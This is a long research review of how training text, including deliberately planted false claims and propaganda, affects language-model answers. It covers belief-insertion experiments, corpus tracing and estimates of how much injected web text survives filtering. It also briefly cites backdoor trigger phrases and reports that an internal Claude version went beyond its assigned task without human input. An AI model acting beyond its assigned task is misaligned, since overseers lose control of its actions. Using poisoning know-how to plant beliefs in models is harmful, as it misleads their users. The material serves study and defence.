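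The false claims unsurprisingly survived post-training, since the data taught the models to be helpful and avoid unsafe replies, not to correct errors about facts such as the height of Mont Blanc. Post-training that rewarded accurate answers might have removed more of the errors. The models had also seen only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether longer training would weaken the effect.

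False medical text has attracted particular attention because the errors could hurt people. Standard medical tests may not reveal these errors, since a test with a few thousand questions will contain few, if any, about the altered claim. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that models trained further on false medical examples score about as well on such tests as models trained on correct ones. Alber and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure. They had clinical reviewers judge how harmful the generated passages were, without telling them which model had written each one.

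### How firmly models hold a false claim

A model could repeat a false sentence when asked and ignore it everywhere else, as the models in the capital game mostly did. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term "belief depth" for how closely a claim added in training behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. They added 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

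One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. For most claims, the trained models applied the falsehood in such tasks. They also stuck to it when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the trained models often argued back with details from the false documents.

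More reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice and compared both temperatures, but its final answer was still 450°F. The longest reasoning they tested was about 1,200 tokens, which is short by current standards.

How well a false claim held up depended heavily on its plausibility. Claims about recent events that the model could not easily check held up best, while claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to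 tell true statements from false ones. A standard probe classified most of the added falsehoods as true. A stricter one, trained specifically to pick out added falsehoods, identified most of them but missed the most plausible.

Models give up a false claim much more easily when it appears only in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a persuasive prompt used the false claim in their work but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise in which a model is trained to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. It reports that this works better than an ordinary prompt, but that the model still gave up the claims in longer arguments more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

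These results seem to conflict with the capital game, where false facts had little effect on decisions. The variety of the text may explain part of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the false capitals in a handful of sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied how different they were, variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect ones. A model trained on a repeated sentence may learn to repeat it, while a model trained on many kinds of document that each rely on the claim may learn what would follow if the claim were true. The true capitals also stayed in the training text of at least some of the models in the game, whereas the documents about cakes competed only with what the model had already learned.

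### False text labelled as false

A document can contain a falsehood without endorsing it. In the hypothetical corpus about the brain, many of the 40 correct documents probably quote the myth to reject it. A sentence such as "It is a myth that people use only 10% of their brains" still trains the model to predict "10%" after "people use only". It may also teach the model that the claim is false, depending on whether the model connects "It is a myth that" with the claim that follows.

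Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached random labels to true and false statements, and their results suggest that models can make this kind of connection. The labels affected pretrained language models, models trained from scratch and even an image classifier. The effect was stronger when each training step used fewer examples, but it was small, and the models first had to learn what the labels meant. An explicit phrase like "this is false" might be more effective because the model has already learned its meaning.

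Some researchers propose training models to reject clearly labelled false statements, as a kind of vaccination. These statements would make up perhaps 5% to 10% of the training set. The timing of the label probably matters. When Slocum and colleagues warned their models about the false training only afterwards, the warning had little effect, though it did not identify which claim was false.

### Average quality and the fate of one claim

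The average accuracy of a corpus is a poor guide to what a model will say about a particular claim. Suppose the 100 documents about the brain, of which 60 repeat the myth and 40 correct it, belong to a corpus of a billion documents, and 5% of that corpus contains serious errors. If a developer deletes 30 of the documents that repeat the myth, the corrections outnumber the rest 40 to 30, but the share of documents with errors falls only to about 4.999997%. If the developer deletes 10 million erroneous documents about other subjects, that share falls to about 4%, but documents repeating the myth still outnumber the corrections 60 to 40.

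In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 99.9% of the 100-billion-token corpus was ordinary text. The other 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, covered at most 100 comparisons, so each false answer was supported by at least a million tokens on average. Few real documents compare, for example, a hippopotamus with an elephant. Slocum and colleagues found that models began to adopt most false claims after training on 1 million to 5 million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more.

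The effect of false documents depends on more than their number. Slocum and colleagues found that they had more effect when they agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly, which matches Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors do more harm than random ones. The amount of competing true text matters too. The model chose the false capitals in about half of the direct comparisons when the text contained 465 true sentences and 500 false ones, and in all of them when it contained 1,000 false ones. False claims also compete with what the model already knows, which would explain why implausible claims are harder to add. The probability the original model gave a false claim was a good predictor of how firmly the claim held after training.

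In the same experiments, Slocum and colleagues got about the same results whether they attributed the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. A source's apparent credibility may matter mainly when documents conflict, which could explain why models favoured newspapers over novels in other experiments. Those two kinds of source gave rival answers, whereas all the new documents here agreed, so the model did not have to choose between them.

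The average quality of a corpus still helps predict a model's accuracy over thousands of questions, since a corpus with more errors will usually have more subjects on which false statements outnumber true ones. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that junk text can reduce how many useful facts a model learns. But even a very accurate corpus can mislead a model about a subject that few documents cover, for instance if most of them repeat one government's account of an event. To predict a model's answer about Mont Blanc, one would have to look at the documents that discuss it.

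## Answers that fall short of the training text or go beyond it

We can predict a model's answers about Mont Blanc from its training documents on the mountain only if the model draws the obvious conclusions from them. People draw many such conclusions easily, but language models can miss one that follows in one step from a sentence they have memorised. Models can also reach conclusions that none of their training documents state, including one that computer scientists had widely assumed to be false.

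### Facts learned in one direction

Anyone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on such a sentence often cannot. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When the training text had put the name first and the model was given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

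The training text also included other facts in both orders, but neither these examples nor a much larger training set helped the model reverse the rest. Yet models easily reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so they can infer "B is A" from "A is B".

The likely cause is how pretraining scores predictions. On the sentence about Hawthorne, it scores the model on predicting his name after the description, but not on predicting the description after his name. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models learn to reverse a fact only if training makes them predict the part that usually comes first. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions separately. The problem can be reduced, however. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small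 model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% by changing the training data.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not identify Tom Cruise as her son. This result is less certain because GPT-4's training text is secret, and post-training may have led it to avoid discussing private individuals.

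### Two facts in two documents

Combining two facts can be just as hard. Suppose one document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Together they entail that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts like these. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer. On the other 243, the models knew both facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step first.

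The models could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one of them came from pretraining. For example, after a model learned from new text that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, it could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that the failures may partly result from the artificial training.

Later experiments suggest that models need practice combining facts about the particular people involved. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on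 those people to as much as 76% in models of the GPT-2 type, but accuracy on everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and size seems to matter. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports the first signs of the ability in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. These reached about 50% on simple two-step questions about birth years, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

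### Current models

The largest models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on real facts, asking, for example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model had to recall the age, 86, and then the element, radon, without writing anything down. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

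| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the last two models, the prompt also listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they give the model more computation before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-step questions was 46%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and suppressed it with a workaround, so there is a small chance that some of it went undetected. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

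GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that limit. Subramani estimates in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that the model can manage four or five steps without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. For one question, the model had to recall that Belgrade's airport bears Nikola Tesla's name, count the letters in "Tesla" and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Another version added a step by describing Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube. Astra was right 70% of the time on that version, and Sol never was. The test is informal, with 24 handwritten questions, but the gap between the two models is large.

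Written reasoning makes the task easier because each intermediate answer becomes part of the text the model reads next. It also helps models recall single facts. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, which summarises tests of 13 models, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. The full paper (2026) adds that reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The reversal problem has therefore shrunk but not disappeared.

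*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact. The extra text gives the model more computation regardless of its content, and stating facts on a related topic makes the right answer easier to retrieve. But the model may invent those related facts. Favouring reasoning without invented facts made the final answers more accurate.

These current models answer many questions wrongly even though their training text contained the fact and they stored it. Giving them time to reason may therefore help more than adding more or better documents.

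### A city that no document names

Models can also learn a fact from evidence spread across thousands of documents, even if none of them states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between these and other cities. A typical training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

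One exact distance places the hidden city on a circle around the known city. A second circle usually leaves two points, and a third leaves only one. The researchers made this harder by adding random errors to the distances and leaving out all known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, and none of them named it or mentioned its country or food.

When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right an average of 56% of the time over ten training runs. A model that had identified the five cities but matched the code names to them at random would have been right about 20% of the time. The models also gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food in multiple-choice questions where the other options came from neighbouring countries. They did both without written reasoning. When the researchers instead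 put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, the opposite of the pattern with reversed facts.

In another experiment, models learned from individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities the models gave to the two options distinguished the coins correctly in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 training runs and all eight GPT-4 runs. But the models performed poorly when the hidden pattern was a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions, and Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability to infer hidden patterns as unreliable.

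The same ability can produce false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models use the same mechanism to draw sound and unsound inferences from new facts. It links concepts that occur together, whether or not one explains the other. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names then behaved as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. It is reasonable to guess that someone who uses such names lived then, but the names do not entail it.

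The answer "City 50337 is Paris" is correct, and the documents together are strong evidence for it, but no single document supports it. A rule that requires one supporting document would therefore reject it, and so would Jaśkowski's logic, which does not combine statements from different sources.

### Two hypotheses about speed

In October 2026, a much harder inference overturned two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list 8, −5, 2, −3, 11, the answer is yes, because 8 − 5 − 3 = 0. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount.

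The other assumption concerns all-pairs shortest paths, the task of finding the shortest distance between every pair of *n* towns from the lengths of the direct roads. Textbook methods take about *n*³ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 3 by a fixed amount.

Decades of failed attempts made both hypotheses look safe, so when researchers could not find a faster method for some other problem, they would try to prove that such a method would also speed up 3SUM or shortest paths. This proof, called a reduction, counted as evidence that the other problem was hard too.

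*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain has no immediate practical use. For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², and this comparison leaves out the new method's enormous fixed overhead. But the hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, so even a tiny one refutes them.

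Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the central algorithm. It solves a problem about networks with two large groups of points and one small group. For many chosen pairs of points, one from each large group, the algorithm finds how many neighbours they share in the small group. This amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, narrow tables of numbers. The proof has three main steps:

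1. It starts from a method for multiplying such tables that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The method splits the calculation into many small branches and computes every entry of the product.
2. The new algorithm skips each branch that none of the selected entries needs. Most of the work lies in proving that this leaves few enough branches, which is true because many entries share the same ones.
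3. Reductions that other researchers had published, some with small changes, turn the faster network algorithm into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

Researchers originally used these reductions to argue that the network problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried and failed to skip parts of the calculation in a similar way, using later identities.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Although no one had asked it to attack the hypotheses, the model instead found the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

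### What counts as support

Before October 2026, the literature on 3SUM favoured a hypothesis that was false, though most careful papers presented it only as a hypothesis. Following the majority of sources can make a model more accurate than the average source, but here it would have given the wrong answer. Yet the 1981 identity, the 1982 method and the main reductions were all in print by 2020, and together they logically implied that the hypothesis was false.

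Logical entailment is too loose a standard for what a corpus supports, because it puts no limit on the length of the argument. A set of mathematics papers entails every theorem that follows from their axioms. By this standard, a model that defended the 3SUM hypothesis in 2021 contradicted its own corpus, as did the experts who wrote much of it. A corpus would also support the correct answer to any open problem that has a proof, even if nobody ever finds the proof.

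Counting only what documents state is too strict. It would exclude the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, the identification of City 50337 as Paris and even the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Tests of language software use a looser definition of entailment, based on what a human reader would infer. This definition would include the birthplace, but it gives the wrong result for 3SUM because expert readers of the same papers inferred that the hypothesis was true.

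A compromise that allowed a limited number of steps would have no obvious place to set the limit. GPT-3 failed at one step, while Claude needed a session of 16 million tokens. It is more useful to look at the reasons given with an answer. If a model in 2025 had said without explanation that the 3SUM hypothesis was false, the answer would have been true and entailed by the literature, but no better than a lucky guess at a birthday. The same answer with a correct proof would have been a discovery, because readers could check the proof without asking how many documents agreed with it.

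### Training against automatic checkers

Pretraining ties a model to human text because it scores the model against what people wrote. A form of post-training common in mathematics and programming instead scores the model with a program that checks its answers. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely.

Suppose a model is being trained to write code that finds the median of a list, and most such code in its corpus handles lists of even length wrongly. Out of 16 attempts, 12 repeat the common mistake and 4 are correct. One of the tests uses the list 1, 2, 3, 10, whose median is 2.5. The 12 wrong programs fail and score 0, and the 4 correct ones score 1, so the average is 0.25. A widely used training method compares each score with this average, then makes the correct programs more probable because they are 0.75 above it and the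 wrong ones less probable because they are 0.25 below it. After many rounds, the model can learn to write the correct version even though most of the code in its corpus is wrong.

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than a set of tests, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A proof that refutes a popular hypothesis gets the same score as a proof of a textbook theorem. In the 3SUM work, Lean checked the results after the paper was finished, so the case does not by itself show that training against a checker led to the discovery.

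A model trained this way depends less on human text, but it still needs enough skill from its corpus to succeed occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Checkers can also miss errors. A program can pass every test and still fail on a list that nobody tested, and Lean does not check whether a formal statement captures what its author meant.

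Most factual questions have no such checker. No program can work out from first principles how much of their brains people use or who started a fire. Developers can instead use a list of reference answers, as in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), where a model answers factual questions without written reasoning and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This could help a model recall facts it has already stored, and many errors in current models are failures of such recall. But the reference answers come from human sources, so if the list contains the myth about the brain, training will reward the model for repeating it.

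## Searches of real training corpora for the source of false answers

When a trained model gives a false answer, researchers can search its training corpus for text that might explain the error. Controlled experiments work in the other direction, starting with a false document and looking for its effect on a model. Searching lets researchers study real errors and real corpora, but finding a relevant document does not prove that the model would have answered differently without it.

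### Tracing one answer

Suppose a model writes, "Scientists proved in 1929 that people use only 10% of their brains." To trace this answer, a researcher first splits it into claims that could be true or false separately: that people use only 10% of their brains, that scientists proved it, and that they did so in 1929. The researcher then searches the corpus for each claim and judges whether the matching documents entail it. Thousands of documents may support the first claim while none support the third, even if many mention that the *World Almanac* repeated the myth in 1929. In that case, the model has probably attached a real date to the wrong event.

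Searching trillions of words quickly requires a special index. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches the entire training text of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The text comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in three stages:

1. The index lists every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up part of an answer, the software finds where it would fall in this order. One of its two neighbours there must share the longest opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest word-for-word match from that point in the answer.
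2. The software drops matches that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer.

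For answers of 458 tokens on average, the first two stages and the fetching took about 4.5 seconds.

A match shows that the corpus contains a particular sequence of words. When OLMo linked Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open the matching web page and check the claim. But the software does not check whether a page's writer endorses the matching words, so it would also match a page that quotes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains to reject it. It would miss a page that words the myth differently, for example by describing nine-tenths of the brain as idle. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

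### Three types of error

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, carried out all three steps on a larger scale. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine areas, such as programming, biographies and scientific references. Software split the responses into small units and checked each one against a trusted source. The researchers then searched public corpora for some of the false units and sorted the errors into three types:

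- **Type A:** the correct fact is in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the false claim is in the corpus, or the corpus contains a statement that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct fact nor the false claim is in the corpus.

Better recall might prevent Type A errors, better training text might prevent Type B errors, and abstaining more readily might prevent Type C errors. The singleton rate is an estimate of how often a model will face questions that can lead to Type C errors.

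However, Ravichander and colleagues point out that an error can be both Type A and Type B if the corpus contains both the correct fact and the false claim. The answer "10%" to the question about the brain would be one example. The types describe what the corpus contains, so they do not show what went wrong when the corpus contradicts itself.

### Software packages that do not exist

Code written by language models sometimes imports a package, a ready-made piece of software, that does not exist. Ravichander and colleagues checked the package names in model-written code against Python's official package index, then searched a public corpus for each missing name.

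| Model | Corpus searched | Found | Not found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 | 45 | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 | 30 | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 | 32 | 45% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 | 30 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 | 22 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 | 12 | 52% |

OLMo is the only model in the table whose developer published its training corpus. For the others, the researchers searched public collections of web pages, which may not resemble the models' actual training corpora. The samples are also small. The share for Llama-3-70B is based on only 29 names, so the true share could be anywhere between about 54% and 85% from sampling error alone.

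As the Llama models got better, the number of names not found in C4 fell from about 30 to 8, while the number found stayed between 18 and 31. The better models seem to have made up fewer names, so the rising share of names found in C4 does not mean that they copied more errors.

Many of these names were not false where they appeared in the corpus. The researchers read documents for five of each model's packages and found names of files in someone's own project, outdated packages, and components of other packages. Some packages have one name in code and another in the index. For example, the check wrongly counted "rest_framework" as invented, but the model's line of code would work, because that is the name used in code for the package the index lists as "djangorestframework". Other names, such as "my_class", look like placeholders from tutorials. A match in this study is therefore weak evidence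 that the model learned a falsehood from its training text.

It would help to know how often equally plausible names that no model produced appear in the corpus. If half of those names did, a 50% match rate for the models' names would show nothing about copying.

### Invented meetings and senators' colleges

Another set of prompts asked about meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as the "famous meeting" between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. For three models that often described such meetings, the researchers sampled 100 cases and looked for documents that mentioned both people. The two names rarely appeared together, even though the search would count a document such as a long history of Europe that mentioned both without suggesting that they met.

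The false claim in these cases came from the user's question, and the models failed to reject it. Alpaca accepted the false claim in 87% of such prompts and GPT-4 in almost none. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that better post-training may explain GPT-4's lower rate.

In the third case, the prompts asked for a US senator who had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, when no such senator existed. Models often named a senator anyway. The researchers examined 500 of these errors and found that, for the Llama models, C4 commonly contained the named senator's real education. These are mostly Type A errors, and the reversal problem may explain some of them. A biography usually gives the senator's name before the college, whereas the prompt gives the college and asks for the name.

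A search of the training corpus can't explain errors a model makes by misreading a document in its prompt. In a sample of 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models, 83 distorted the supplied article and 17 added something from outside it.

### From a match to a cause

To prove that a document caused an error, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions instead estimate how an answer would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the model during training. Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens, so their tool uses wording shared by the answer and the training text as a rough sign of influence.

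Ravichander and colleagues also leave causation to future work. They add that they searched for facts as the models stated them, and that a corpus may only imply a fact. For example, if one document gives the year Watt died and another gives the year Nietzsche was born, together they imply that the two men never met, but a search for the meeting would find neither document.

Researchers can also test a model whose corpus is secret by giving it the start of a document and checking whether it reproduces the rest. If the passage is long and unusual, a correct continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. Recent studies look for propaganda by combining this test with searches of public web archives.

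### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training text rather than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their corpus.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's main English-language site. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had appeared in a single crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. They matter most for questions that few other pages address.

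Counting pages by web address can also exaggerate the problem. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found almost 2 million documents from 2024 on a list of 306 sites associated with the network, but estimates that only about 2.68% of all the documents found were clear propaganda. About two-thirds were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both countries have long-established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, so the count probably includes a good deal of ordinary journalism.

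DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, had learned state propaganda. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers gave it the opening of an older article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

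The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab concludes that archived pages do not always reach a model's training text. This is true because developers filter the archive, but the test could also have failed because a model can train on a page without memorising it. Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, were unlikely to reach training text. Their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do, so the archived pages were empty.

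DFRLab describes training data as "already compromised" and expects the Pravda articles to skew future models. The completion tests do not establish this, because a model that can reproduce RT's article from its first sentence might still answer that the story is false when a user asks about the laboratories.

### How much planted text survives filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text that outsiders add to web pages would reach a training corpus. They worked with archived copies of pages and did not post anything on live sites. Their estimate is the product of three shares:

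- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had reader comments.
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Olmo 3's corpus.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in that corpus. But planted text would reach that level only if someone tried to add it to every page in the crawl. The estimate also rests on one set of filters, and it may be too high if sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not show.

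The filters offered little protection against the inserted comments specifically. Documents containing them passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for documents with their original comments. This is unsurprising, since the filters do not check claims. Advertisements never reached the text, for the same reason the Glassbridge articles did not.

Graf and colleagues then pretrained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When such text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without it. After post-training, these figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%.

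Zhang and colleagues had found that similar preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training data, which may explain why their results differ, but neither tested this.

DFRLab and Graf and colleagues both cite an earlier finding that 250 documents are enough to compromise a large model, but that finding concerns secret phrases that trigger unwanted behaviour. Nothing else in the corpus contradicts what the model learns about such a phrase, as other documents would for a false claim about Ukraine.

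### State media and copies of it

Training text contains much more material from ordinary state media than from the Pravda network. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

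A search of the Chinese documents found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

The last figure matters for anyone who tries to remove state media by blocking websites. In their own audit, Li and colleagues searched a different corpus by web address and found that state media supplied only 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The corpora and definitions differ, but copies on other sites probably account for much of the gap. A model or a reader would have trouble recognising these copies as state media and could mistake them for independent confirmation.

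Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. Newer models complete more of the state phrases.

### Further training on scripted news

The completion test shows that models have seen the text, but not that the text changed their answers. Waight and colleagues therefore continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original corpus. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three copies then received the same post-training in English.

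After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with unscripted news matters most because it separates the effect of the script from the effect of training on Chinese news about the same subjects.

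The researchers asked the models whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share many characters with it, such as Japanese.

These results show that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift may differ in commercial systems. A model trained on little Chinese text has little other material to offset several thousand new articles. Waight and colleagues also do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

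They looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language, found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models' answers to questions in the local language also tended to be more favourable to governments with less media freedom. Both results are consistent with state media influencing the models, but other differences between web pages in each language could contribute.

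A favourable answer can be true, so the study is better evidence that training text can slant a model's answers than that it can make them false.

### Training text and live search results

Many chatbots can search the web while they answer, so a false answer may come from a search result rather than the training corpus. If a chatbot repeats an article published an hour ago, it must have found the article through search. If it repeats an old article, the text could have come from either search or training.

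Whether a false answer comes from training text or from search results affects what a developer can do about it. DFRLab notes that a developer can block a site from search results immediately, but removing material from a model's training requires expensive retraining. A model that is good at rejecting myths from its training may also repeat a false claim from a convincing page in its search results.

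Li and colleagues tested the effect of search separately by giving four models state media articles along with questions about 251 disputed territories. The articles pushed answers towards the claims of the country that published them. They reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and increased it in only 2. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead increased agreement in 7 of 8 cases, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the reference for correct answers. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may handle such sources better.

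### Deliberate seeding or scarce coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. NewsGuard blamed deliberate seeding, in which propagandists publish text so that models will train on it or find it through search.

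Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue instead that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly when reliable sources have written little on a topic, a gap that researchers call a data void. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times, in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, only four used the links to support a false claim.

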